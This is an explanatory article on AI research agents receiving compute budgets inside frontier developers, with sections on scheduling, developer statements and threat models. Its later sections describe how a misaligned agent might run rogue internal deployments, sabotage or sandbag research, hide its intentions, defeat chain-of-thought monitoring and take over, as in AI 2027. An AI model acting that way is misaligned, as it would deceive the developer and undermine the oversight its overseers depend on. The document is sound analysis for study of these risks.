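# Compute budgets granted to AI systems that automate research inside AI developers

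## What a research compute budget is and how an AI agent comes to spend one

A research compute budget is an amount of computing power, or compute, that an AI developer sets aside for work on its own models. Traditionally, human researchers have spent it, mostly on experiments. Frontier developers (companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable general AI models) now hand part of this work to research agents, which are AI systems that carry out machine learning research tasks by writing code, launching jobs and reading results. Experiments need a lot of compute, so an agent that runs them directs some of the developer's most expensive equipment. How worrying this is depends partly on the amount of compute and partly on what exactly an agent receives when a developer lets it run experiments.

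### From request to result

SkyPilot, an open-source project whose software launches computing jobs, published an account of a small research task. Its team gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a script that trains a small language model and asked it to make the model better at predicting text. The task came from autoresearch, a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. The agent could change anything in the training script, such as the shape of the network or how fast it learns, but it could not change the file that prepares the data and computes the score. Every training run had to stop after five minutes.

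The agent began by editing the script, which took about 30 seconds. It then submitted a job, which is a program together with a description of the hardware it needs. This job needed one accelerator, a chip such as a GPU or TPU that does the arithmetic of training and running AI models. The agent had 16 accelerators, 13 Nvidia H100s and three somewhat faster H200s. They were in two clusters, which are groups of networked machines whose chips can share work. If a chip was busy, the new job waited for the old one to finish. The job ran for five minutes and then printed its score, the number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text it has not trained on (lower is better). The agent read the score, kept the change if it had helped, and went on to the next idea.

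Over eight hours, the agent submitted about 910 jobs, about 700 of which gave valid results, and the score fell from 1.003 to 0.974. Such work is usually measured in GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one chip in use for one hour, so 16 chips used for eight hours is 128 GPU-hours.

The agent also decided, without being asked, which chips to use for which runs. It noticed that identical scripts scored better on the H200s, because the faster chip fits more training steps into five minutes. From then on it screened ideas on the H100s, ten or more at a time, and repeated the best two or three on the H200s. The SkyPilot team had fixed the number of chips and the length of a run but let the agent decide how to divide the chips among ideas.

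### How a cluster shares out its chips

In that test the agent had its 16 chips to itself. On a developer's main clusters it would compete with other users, and a job scheduler would decide which job runs where and when. Slurm is a common one. The *Quick Start User Guide* from SchedMD, the company that develops Slurm, says administrators group machines into partitions, each with its own limits on job size, running time and who may submit jobs. *Introduction to Slurm*, a guide from the Canadian AI institute Amii, explains that Slurm places each submitted job in a queue and calculates its priority from factors such as the user's recent consumption and the job's age. Once the job reaches the top and enough chips are free, Slurm reserves them and starts the program, and the operating system limits it to the resources the job requested. A user can check why a job is still waiting, cancel it at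 any point, and afterwards see what it used.

*Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) analysed 11 months of records from two Meta research clusters with about 24,000 GPUs between them. Each group of users had a quota, a maximum number of GPUs that depended on its project's allocation. A job's priority depended on that allocation and on how long the job had been waiting. After two hours, a running job could lose its GPUs to one with higher priority, and no job could run for more than seven days. Users submitted about 11,600 jobs a day to the clusters, which were more than 80% busy. On the larger cluster, 60% of jobs finished normally, 24% failed because the program stopped with an error, and 10% were stopped to make room for higher-priority jobs.

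At that volume, the scheduler works by rule. People decide how much compute each project gets, and the scheduler then calculates whether each job runs or waits. It would handle an AI agent's job the same way, and the job would go through if the agent had a valid account and unused quota.

The Meta records also show that the number of experiments is a poor guide to the compute they use. More than 90% of jobs ran on a single server of eight GPUs or less, but they took less than 10% of GPU time. On the larger cluster, jobs of 256 GPUs or more took over 66% of GPU time. Similarly, one job on 1,024 chips would use as many GPU-hours in under eight minutes as all 910 of SkyPilot's submissions, which used 128. Meta's clusters served many kinds of research and ran on chips a generation older than the H100, so the proportions at a frontier developer in 2026 may well differ, but the basic pattern of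 many small jobs and a few enormous ones is likely to hold.

### What a developer uses compute for

An AI developer uses compute mainly for experiments, final training runs and inference. Experiments include trials, tests and models that the developer never releases. Final training runs produce the released models. Inference is running models after training, chiefly to answer customers. Research compute usually means the compute for the first two, which covers everything that goes into making models.

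Final training runs appear to account for a small part of what AI developers spend on research compute. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that such runs took 9.6% of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. The rest went to experiments at various scales, generating artificial training data, and other research. The shares were 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese developers whose stock market filings disclose their research spending.

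These estimates have wide margins of error, and they measure spending. Chips sit idle more often during experiments, between runs or while somebody looks for a bug, so the final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation than of the cost. Even so, running experiments appears to be by far the largest part of research compute, and it is the part that research agents are best placed to take over.

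### Compute consumed and compute directed

A research agent is a trained model, so it uses inference compute whenever it runs, including for every line of code it writes and every log it reads. The jobs it launches use additional compute, called experimental compute. Published figures often give only one of these amounts, or the sum of the two.

Suppose an agent uses $60 of inference in a day and launches ten jobs, each running on eight GPUs for two hours. The jobs use 160 GPU-hours, which at $2 per GPU-hour cost $320, more than five times as much as the agent's own reasoning. If the agent requested 64 GPUs for each job instead, the jobs would cost $2,560 and the inference would still cost $60. The cost of the jobs doesn't depend on the cost of the inference, because requesting 64 GPUs takes no more reasoning than requesting eight.

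The gap was even wider in SkyPilot's test, which spent about $9 on inference and roughly $260 on GPU time, a ratio of nearly thirty to one. Inference can also cost more than GPU time. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a project by Chen, Wen and Kirchner from Anthropic's fellowship programme, agents searched for training methods that make small models less deceptive or less prone to flattery. Each agent cost about $4 an hour in inference. Each method it proposed got about 30 minutes of training on one H200. At SkyPilot's price of about $2.30 an hour, even an H200 training continuously would have cost less than the agent's inference. When a task suits small models, an agent has little compute to direct, however long it works.

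Two other accounts do not show how much compute the agents' experiments used. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues let nine agents choose their own experiments on a problem in AI oversight and reported a total cost of about $18,000 "in compute and API calls", or $22 for each hour an agent worked. Readers cannot tell from that total whether the agents mostly reasoned or mostly trained models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives dollar figures for researchers' use of agents, over $600 a day for the median researcher by mid-August 2026, but these cover only inference. The report counts experiments separately, but the Meta records suggest that the number of experiments says little about their size. Treating the $600 as the cost of all the compute that agents control could therefore be wrong by a large factor.

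### Access, budget and ownership

An agent can "have" compute in several senses, and much of the disagreement over the danger depends on which sense applies.

The weakest is permission to submit jobs, which is roughly what Chen and colleagues' agents had. They chose which method to try, but before any training began, another Claude model acting as a monitor read the code and rejected it if it broke set rules, for instance by training on the test data. Each method that passed got the same half hour, so an agent could not give more time to promising ideas and less to others.

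A delegated compute budget gives the agent that decision. It is an amount of compute that the agent may spend, within set limits, on experiments it chooses. SkyPilot's 16 chips for a night are a small example. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a larger one, in which two coding agents spent two weeks trying to train a small model in fewer steps. The company let them launch jobs on whatever machines in its cluster were idle. The agents made about 10,000 runs, using about 14,000 hours of H200 chip time and 23.9 billion tokens (the units of text a model processes). Humans intervened around 100 times, mostly to see what an agent was working on, but sometimes to enforce a rule or stop it fixating on one method.

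Frontier developers appear to have begun granting compute to AI agents. *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads development of Google's Gemini models, said on the company's podcast that agents now control a share of its compute and decide which experiments to run with it. The company has not disclosed the share's size. The report comes from a minor news site, and the agents could control anything from a few idle machines to a large standing allocation.

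An agent that owned its compute would have the right to keep it, sell it, lend it out, or refuse to give it back. None of the agents above had any of these rights. Whoever runs the cluster can cancel a job, cut a quota or close an account. The developer may not own the chips either. MiniMax rents all its research compute from cloud companies, according to Denain and Wu.

Ownership is fairly easy to distinguish from anything short of it, but permission and a budget are much harder to tell apart. A scheduler checks who is submitting a job, how many chips it needs and for how long, but not what the job is for. An agent that works through a researcher's account could therefore launch anything the researcher's quota allows. Only its instructions, and any monitoring the developer has added, as Chen and colleagues did, confine it to the experiment it was meant to run. A developer could thus give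 an agent the practical means to spend a large budget without deciding to grant one.

### The argument in four premises

The argument under examination concerns a misaligned AI system, one that pursues goals its developer did not intend. Most accounts of how such a system could become dangerous have it acquire resources first, by earning money, say, or by breaking into other people's computers. Research compute might make that unnecessary, because the developer would hand the resource over willingly, for work that it wants done. The argument has four premises:

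1. AI agents will do most of the research at frontier developers.
2. That research needs very large amounts of compute.
3. Humans will stop choosing each job and will leave it to the agents to divide the compute among experiments.
4. An AI system that holds compute on these terms can turn it to ends other than the research.

If all four hold, a misaligned system could build up power from inside a developer without earning or stealing anything outside it. Later sections test whether each one holds.

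Premises 1 and 2 are about quantity, mainly how much compute agents direct. Premise 3 is the step from permission to a budget. OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. Agents could still choose most of the individual jobs under those priorities, so the statement does not settle how much compute they direct.

The argument depends most on premise 4, because without it the other three describe only a very large research programme staffed by AI agents. Premise 4 requires only that temporary control be enough, so the agent need not own anything. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on Astra, one of its models, after early evidence that it might have critical cyber capabilities. Within a week, the GPUs allocated to that class of model fell by 59.2% in the training work OpenAI tracked. Increased allocation to other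 models offset about 85% of the drop, and OpenAI concluded that compute under new controls "remains valuable and flexible". So the hardware does move easily from one use to another, but OpenAI's own researchers moved it openly between approved projects. An agent with a purpose of its own would have to move it without anyone noticing, or without anyone being able to stop it.

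## The developers' case for giving AI agents research compute

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all plan for AI systems to do a growing share of their research. OpenAI has set dates by which an AI system should be able to do certain kinds of research. A senior executive at Google DeepMind has said that agents already control some of the company's compute. Anthropic has defined a rate of AI-driven progress at which it plans to take extra precautions, and in November 2026 it announced that it had reached that rate. Only the Google DeepMind statement describes a grant of compute. For the other two companies, readers have to infer the terms of any grant from what the companies say about labour and speed.

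### OpenAI's research intern and automated researcher

OpenAI announced its goals in autumn 2025 on a livestream with its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. According to The Information, Pachocki said the company expected to have AI systems that could do intern-level research by September 2026 and more advanced research by March 2028.

In an interview with MIT Technology Review, Pachocki envisioned the 2028 system as "a whole research lab in a data center" (Heaven, 2026, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*). Humans would set the goals, and many agents would work together, indefinitely if necessary, on problems too large or complex for people. He did not expect such systems to be as smart as people in every way by 2028, but he thought they could transform research anyway.

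Doug Downey of the Allen Institute for AI was more cautious. He told Heaven that errors compound when a system chains many tasks together. For example, an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time would complete a 20-step task correctly only about 36% of the time, unless it or a person corrected mistakes along the way.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had built the research intern, which it defined as a system that handles "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This definition is fairly modest, because a person still specifies the task and directs the work, whereas Heaven had described the planned intern as able to handle such tasks independently. People also often had to step in, even on successful tasks of four to eight hours.

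OpenAI describes the automated AI researcher it plans for March 2028 as a system that will work "under human supervision" to advance both deep learning and alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend). Kahn (2026), in the Fortune article *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes it as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. If Kahn is right, the system would also have to decide how much compute each question deserved, which amounts to a delegated budget, whereas an intern could work with the compute that came with its assigned task.

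### Google DeepMind's agents and the next Gemini

Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, made his statement about compute in an interview with Hannah Fry on Google DeepMind's podcast. The podcast directory moon.fm (2026) dates the episode to 19 November 2026 and lists recursive self-improvement among its topics. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems helping to build more capable successors, which then help to build the next.

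In *Deepmind*, a German news item that draws on a report by The Decoder, Schock (2026) wrote that the agents use their share of the compute to plan and evaluate experiments for the next Gemini model. Faisal adds that the agents manage the budgets for this work. Both accounts are second-hand, so their exact wording may not be reliable. But if they are broadly right, Google DeepMind lets agents decide what some of its compute is used for, as well as submit jobs.

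Kavukcuoglu left out most of what an outsider would need to judge the grant. Faisal notes that, besides the share of compute, the podcast account omits which experiments the agents may run, what approvals they need, and how often people review their work. The approval rules matter most for premise 3, that humans will stop choosing each job. If a person must approve every large run, the agents are closer to proposing runs than controlling them. If nobody has to, the premise already holds for part of a frontier developer's compute.

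Kavukcuoglu also gave little explanation for the change. Faisal reports that Kavukcuoglu presented it as part of a wider shift at the company, from separate teams for projects such as the protein-folding system AlphaFold to one general approach for science and products. That shift may explain why Google DeepMind has a general-purpose agent that can do research, but not why the agent, rather than a researcher, should divide up the compute. Kavukcuoglu said that full recursive self-improvement was still far away, so he presumably sees the grant as a limited step.

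### Anthropic's threshold for accelerated progress

Anthropic has treated automated research mainly as a risk to manage. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic (2026) describes as a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks from advanced AI, includes a threshold for automated research and development. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that one of the two ways to meet this threshold is to have a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost.

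The other concerns how fast Anthropic's models improve. The company must observe, or expect, two years' worth of ordinary progress in a single year. "Ordinary" means both the pace it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to, say, more staff or compute. Finally, the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues.

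On 9 November 2026, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 (a report published with the new model), Anthropic wrote that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, in an amended prospectus for its planned sale of shares, Anthropic wrote that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the system card concerns a single model and the prospectus concerns where the company's research is heading.

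A good reason to let expectations count is that test results can show models improving faster only after the research behind those models is finished, so a developer that waited for the results would take its precautions late. Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that it had in the past failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it happened.

It is also hard to say exactly when progress has doubled. In its August risk report, Anthropic estimated the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had access to a private version of that report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner adds that, by METR's calculation, Anthropic's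 private figures implied a factor of 1.97. Even so, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

Outsiders cannot check the November decision, because it rests on forecasts that Anthropic has kept private. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and Zinner notes that this included forecasts for future models. The announcement is therefore good evidence that Anthropic expects AI to speed up its research greatly, but weaker evidence of how much it has already done so. It also gives no information about how much compute Anthropic's agents direct, because the company could meet its threshold with agents that only wrote code, or give agents a large share of its chips without meeting it.

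### Speed, labour and competition

Faster progress is the most obvious reason to automate research, and it depends on compute as well as labor. Suppose that half the time between an idea and its result is spent on human work, such as writing code, and half on waiting for training runs to finish. If agents do the human half twice as fast, the project takes three quarters as long, and the pace of research rises by a third. Even if the agents did their half instantly, the pace would only double. After that, a developer could go faster only by running the experiments on more compute or by choosing them better. This is why doubling researchers' productivity is not the same as doubling the rate of progress, a distinction Anthropic draws in its policy.

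OpenAI appears to expect something similar. In its September post, it called compute a "gating factor" that may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. It also noted that its researchers were each running more experiments than ever, but that its available compute had also grown significantly, so agents may account for only part of the increase.

In *An Alien Mind*, an essay OpenAI published the same day, Pachocki (2026) went further, calling automated AI research "a more dramatic form of scaling intelligence with compute". He wrote that around 2017 OpenAI saw consistent returns from more compute across several projects and began to seek much more of it than it had planned. He regards new algorithms largely as discoveries made along the way, since progress on them tends to go with access to compute. If that is right, an automated researcher without much compute would be of limited use, which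 supports premise 2, that the research needs very large amounts. He named no amount, though, and did not say whether people or agents would decide how to use it.

The labour argument is that an AI system can do work for which a developer would otherwise have to find and pay a person, and that the developer can run many copies of it at once. Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, told The Information that for most tasks he would choose the company's GPT-5.6 model over a human research intern. Anthropic's threshold also includes cost, as it requires a model to be able to replace the research staff at a competitive price. OpenAI wrote about lowering "the cost of advanced intelligence" for everyone as a result of the research, but neither of its September documents gave savings on salaries as a reason.

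These arguments from labour don't by themselves justify a compute budget. A human intern usually gets a project and enough chips to carry it out, and a developer could treat an AI intern the same way. The need for a budget arises when a developer runs thousands of agents, because a person would struggle to ration chips to each one, and the developer would lose some of the speed it had gained while agents waited for an answer.

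Competition gives each developer a reason to proceed even if it would prefer everyone to slow down. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI focuses its research on recursive self-improvement because "it is the only way to remain at the frontier of AI research". He added that he did not think greatly accelerating such research was right for the research community as a whole, especially in the short term. Anthropic is in a similar position. It told METR that its redactions were meant to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers", but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for slower progress at the frontier. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) argues that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on whether its developer is willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong.

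The competitive argument can be reasonable for one company and still bad for all of them together. If every developer automates its research because the others are, each helps create the pressure it cites. The argument helps explain why developers will probably grant compute to agents, but it is poor evidence that doing so is safe.

### The argument from automated alignment research

The developers' most ambitious argument is that automated research could make AI safer. OpenAI wrote that it pursues this work partly because the work could help solve alignment, and that "an automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher".

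Most of the reasoning comes from Pachocki's essay. Nobody has a satisfactory theory of how a trained model will behave in situations unlike those it met in training, and he thinks people are unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. Progress on alignment has also tended to accompany progress on AI in general. His examples include reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers guide its training, and monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. The first was both an advance in alignment and key to the first AI assistants, and the second became possible through the development of reasoning models. He concludes that developers should direct their increasingly automated research at alignment, use the results to argue that a more capable system is safe, build it, and repeat. He also wrote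 that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics with more focus, but does not prioritise this because automated research and alignment are more urgent.

Some evidence, such as the project by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, suggests that agents can do research of this kind. But their agents worked on small models and needed little compute, so the project gives no reason to grant agents a large budget. The case for a large budget also depends on the assumption that results from small models don't carry over to large ones. This is plausible, since Pachocki himself warns that more capable models will face situations increasingly different from their training.

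A more serious problem is that the same agents may speed up capabilities more than alignment. An agent that improves a language model can check its progress against a single score, as the agent in SkyPilot's test did. It is much harder to measure whether a model will keep its values when it believes nobody is watching. Pachocki says current training methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster than hard-to-measure ones. If this also applies to research, agents will be better at making models stronger than at making them trustworthy. OpenAI concedes that it "cannot assume that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace".

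The agents themselves may also be misaligned. A misaligned agent might deliberately do alignment research badly, or recommend a method that leaves its own goals intact, and people would have to notice. Checking research is often easier than doing it, but it may still be too hard if thousands of agents are producing the research and the best tests of alignment are unreliable.

What this argument justifies therefore depends on whether developers can automate alignment research without also automating other AI research. If they can, it justifies a compute budget only for alignment work. If Pachocki is right that the two are closely intertwined, it justifies a broader grant, but that grant would also speed up development of the systems that the alignment research is supposed to make safe. OpenAI could ease this worry by reserving a stated share of its agents' compute for alignment, but it made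 no such commitment in either September document.

Pachocki makes a related argument from defence, which he calls the strongest he sees for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. He writes that AI systems are becoming superhuman at breaking into computers and that people will need powerful, aligned AI to secure infrastructure and stop rogue agents. Kahn calls this circular, because it answers the dangers of powerful AI with more powerful AI. That seems slightly unfair, since the danger Pachocki describes comes largely from other people's systems, and a developer that cannot stop those systems may well need a defence against them. But a defensive model can be dangerous too if its developer fails to align it, and other developers may treat it as another reason to hurry. Pachocki seems to recognise this, as he warns that the need for defence must not become an excuse for recklessness.

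### Commitments on human oversight

OpenAI wrote that it does "not yet know how to safely get all the way" to full recursive self-improvement with aligned systems. It wants useful automated research but says rapid self-improvement is not necessarily an outcome to pursue. People at the company still decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system, and OpenAI promises to slow or stop development if it cannot make a system safe enough. It had already paused some training in July 2026 after a security incident. In *AI progress and recommendations*, OpenAI also wrote that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to "robustly align and control them".

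These commitments cover large decisions, such as whether to train or release a model. OpenAI does not promise that a person will approve each experiment, or that agents will never divide compute among themselves. It could keep all of its commitments and still grant agents a very large budget.

Anthropic's plans are more specific about day-to-day supervision. It warned in its prospectus that, as its Claude models speed up its work, it "may lose visibility across certain processes". According to Zinner, its policy includes a plan for an "eyes on everything" state, in which the company would record all critical AI development activity and use AI to search the records for security threats and worrying behaviour by both people and AI systems. It also plans to test its models' alignment systematically and to produce reports that outsiders will review. The recording would suit a research cluster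 fairly well, since job schedulers already keep some of these records. But it is still a plan, and other AI systems would do much of the monitoring. Anthropic also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Google DeepMind's main safeguard is the agents' written reasoning. Faisal reports that the company does not reward or penalise the chain of thought during training, so an agent has less reason to disguise it, and people can read what an agent intends before it acts. Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan argue that developers must try to keep models' reasoning readable, in an essay on the website of the DeepMind Institute, which publishes the company's essays on advanced AI. The safeguard works only if a person or monitoring system reads the reasoning and can stop the job in time, and Kavukcuoglu did not say how often that happens.

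OpenAI has relied on the same method for several years, but Pachocki writes that the company's ability to depend on it is "progressively diminishing". Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other agents, and developers do have to supervise those messages in training. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing out their reasoning. Pachocki hopes to repair the method, partly by training monitors that examine a model's internal workings directly, but he expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress.

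## The case that research compute will be the largest and most dangerous grant to an AI

An AI system that escaped from its developer would have to earn or steal the money for servers, find sellers who ask few questions, and stay hidden while the developer searched for it. A research agent that stays with its developer has none of these problems, because the developer gives it chips, code, access to model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and a legitimate reason to use them.

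People who consider research compute dangerous start from this contrast. They also expect the grant to be very large and to keep growing, and they think a misaligned system would often do better by keeping its job than by escaping.

### Outside and inside a developer

Xu and Shulman (2021), in *Rogue AGI Embodies Valuable Intellectual Property*, examined a simple story in which a company, Alpha, spends a trillion dollars on an AI system, Alice, which copies itself onto the internet, outcompetes Alpha and takes over the world. They pointed out that Alpha would begin with between 100 and a million times Alice's resources. Alice could catch up only if Alpha had to accept a very large handicap to keep its own copy of Alice aligned.

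They compared Alice to an employee who leaves a trillion-dollar hedge fund with $100 million, a ten-thousandth of the fund's money. Even if the employee's capital doubled each year relative to the fund's, it would take about 13 years to catch up. With more ordinary returns, such as 10% a year against the fund's 5%, it would take nearly 200 years.

Xu and Shulman then argued that the gap is smaller than it looks. The employee also knows the fund's trading strategies, and Alice similarly takes its own weights, which cost Alpha a trillion dollars to produce. Xu and Shulman estimated that a rival company might pay between $50 billion and $1.5 trillion for those weights, although their assumptions seem to give an upper figure of only half that. In a comment on the essay, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo objected to measuring the contest in resources at all. He argued that a few conquistadors had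 defeated far larger powers, and that an escaped AI would be free of the legal and ethical limits on the copy its developer kept.

Both replies are reasonable, but neither makes escape look better than staying. The weights are worth that much only to a buyer with enough chips to run them, so an AI that sold itself would probably end up working in another company's data centre. Even if an AI with few resources could win, it would presumably prefer to have more.

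The distinction between rogue deployments inside and outside the developer's data centre comes from Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments*, which used "rogue deployment" for an AI system running without its developer's safety measures. Redwood Research's *Prioritizing threats for AI control* argued that deployments inside the data centre could use much more compute, though it called their viability "quite unclear".

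A delegated compute budget extends this argument, because the agent already has permission to use the compute. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), quotes METR's judgement that developers' internal agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments, but it is more concerned with agents that decide which experiments to run. A misaligned agent in that position could spend compute on research that harms the company's interests, such as improving its own hacking ability. It could also approve safety experiments that waste resources, or steer the company towards models that are harder to monitor. Reviewers might find such choices harder to catch than bad code, since a deliberately poor research decision can look like an honest mistake.

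### How AI 2027 divides a developer's compute

AI 2027, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors published in April 2025, is the best-known attempt to quantify the grant. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, as AI systems take over its research. In June 2027, OpenBrain uses 6% of its compute to run 250,000 copies of its model Agent-3, and 25% for experiments. Human researchers give high-level feedback and spend most of their time trying to keep up with the results.

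*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, breaks down all the compute of a leading developer. The figures, including those for 2024, are estimates from April 2025. The last column covers the final quarter of 2027 and assumes the company is still racing its rivals.

| Use of compute | 2024 | 2026 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Generating training data | 20% | 20% | 22% |
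| Research experiments | 4% | 6% | 35% |
| Running AI researchers | 1% | 4% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 28% | 13% |
| Monitoring | 2% | 2% | 4% |
| Total, in H100-equivalents | 250,000 | 4 million | 15 million |

An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip, a unit used to count different kinds of chips together. In the forecast, compute for experiments grows from about 10,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to more than 5 million in late 2027, partly because experiments get a larger share of the company's compute and partly because the company has 60 times as much. Dean expected the company to spend $45 billion on compute in that last quarter. If agents chose all the experiments, they would direct about $16 billion of it.

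By late 2027 the agents' experiments use almost six times as much compute as the agents themselves. Dean kept the agents' share at 6% because the company would already have plenty of research labour, and running more agents would leave less compute for their experiments.

Dean called this part of his work "a best guess not an informed forecast". The total has grown faster than he expected, at least in money. He projected that a leading developer would spend $30 billion on compute in 2026, but Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion.

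Dean's starting point for experiments looks too low. He put compute for training runs at ten times compute for experiments in 2024, but Denain and Wu estimated that final training runs took less than a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research compute that year. Definitions explain part of the difference, since Dean's training runs include attempts at larger models, which Denain and Wu would count as experiments if OpenAI never released the result. But definitions are unlikely to explain all of it. Epoch AI points out that frontier companies have many plausible research directions and must spend heavily to learn which ideas work at scale.

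If so, the rise in the table is steep partly because the first figure is too low, which makes the forecast less reliable but the grant easier to imagine. A developer could give agents control of a great deal of compute just by letting them choose the experiments that people choose now, without first moving a third of its chips into experiments.

Later work by the same group has mostly changed the dates. A note added to AI 2027 in July 2025 pushed back the median forecast for a superhuman coder by a year and a half. In episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026), Lifland said that Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence had moved from 2028, when AI 2027 came out, to around 2030. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario from July 2026, has superintelligence arriving in 2030 unless the American and Chinese governments act to delay it. That scenario is presented as a recommendation,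 not a prediction of what governments will do.

Lifland also now thinks a close race is more likely than the clear lead AI 2027 gave one company, because compute has turned out to be less concentrated than the group assumed. This revision matters more for the size of the grant than the later date, which leaves the argument mostly unchanged. If each company has a smaller share of the world's chips, an AI inside one of them has less of an advantage over its rivals.

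### Why the grant might grow by itself

In AI 2027, a company ends up giving AI systems millions of chips without anyone deciding to in advance, because each increase looks sensible at the time.

In the AI 2027 scenario, the process begins when labour stops being scarce. In the spring of 2027, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which do as much coding as 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed. Algorithmic progress becomes only four times faster, because other things, including experiments, now limit it. Running more agents would therefore help little, and the company gains more by giving its existing agents more compute for experiments. Those experiments help produce Agent-4, which is better at research than any human. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of it at about 50 times human speed, and compute for experiments becomes even scarcer.

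The agents also gain a say in how the company divides its resources. Agent-3 begins by suggesting allocations, and OpenBrain's staff are sceptical at first but defer to it more as it builds a good record on short-term decisions. Companies often treat promising managers this way, and a developer that did the same with an AI system could end up letting it help set its own budget.

Competition pushes developers to automate more of their research sooner. AI 2027 describes a company that moves faster as it automates more of its research cycle, and Pistillo and colleagues explain why the last human steps are the most tempting to remove. Suppose a project has ten steps of equal length, and agents can do a step almost instantly. Automating the first step cuts the project's length by a tenth. Once agents do eight of the steps, automating the ninth cuts the remaining time in half. Pistillo and colleagues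 quote Anthropic's report that its Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. Without that waiting, the same session could finish in about a fifth of the time.

They also report that the share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. This is good evidence that a developer can hand over work quickly, and it supports premise 1, that agents will do most of the research. It is weaker evidence about compute, because the projects Claude leads may be small.

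The growth might also stall. A more capable agent might need less compute for the same progress because it would waste fewer experiments, although a company in a race would probably use the saved compute to go faster. Each round of research also has to improve the next model enough to justify a larger budget, and the easiest improvements may run out. Paying customers compete for the same chips. Dean's forecast largely avoids this conflict by assuming that total compute grows very fast. Customers' share falls by more than half, but their compute still grows from about 75,000 H100-equivalents to 2 million, so the company can expand its business and its research together. If chips became scarcer, the company would have to choose between the two.

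More worryingly, the process rewards good results whether or not the agent is trustworthy. An aligned agent does good research because its developer wants it to, but a misaligned agent that wanted a larger budget would also have reason to do good research. In AI 2027, the results of OpenBrain's tests of Agent-3 fit equally well with it having adopted the intended values and with it biding its time. Most people at the company assume the first, and Agent-3 keeps its access.

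### Why a misaligned system might keep working

In AI 2027, Agent-4 stays at OpenBrain and sabotages the company's research so that the next model, Agent-5, will serve Agent-4's interests instead of the company's. AXRP host Daniel Filan observed on the show that people often expect a misaligned AI to want to escape. Lifland said Kokotajlo had for some time been pressing the idea that such an AI might do better by staying. Kokotajlo's 2021 comment doesn't contradict this, because an AI could be able to escape and still be better off staying.

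Lifland gave several reasons for an AI to stay inside its developer. An escaped AI would probably have too little compute to improve itself as fast as the AI systems still inside the companies, so its successors would overtake it. Taking over more machines would raise its chance of being noticed, and people might then unite against it. He thought it could seize few GPUs without attracting attention, because the leading companies controlled most of them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) found that most of the world's AI compute was still in use elsewhere, so he may have overstated the difficulty. But chips outside the frontier developers also have owners, and an escaped AI would have to get them to sell or keep them from noticing.

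Lifland thinks compute is only one reason for an AI to stay at the company rather than escape. A company that finds its AI systems more capable than its staff will let them make strategic decisions, and officials who see this working may start to rely on them too. An AI that stayed could gain influence over powerful people who would try to shut it down if it escaped.

An AI may also lose little by waiting. In the scenario, OpenBrain has superintelligence by December 2027, and humans have effectively lost control by about then, but the AI does not move openly against them until 2030. It spends the time building factories and robots, until it can manage without people. Lifland said the group had no strong view on the exact delay. They reasoned that by this stage the AI faces almost no risk of humans taking back control, so it gains more from making sure of success than it loses by waiting.

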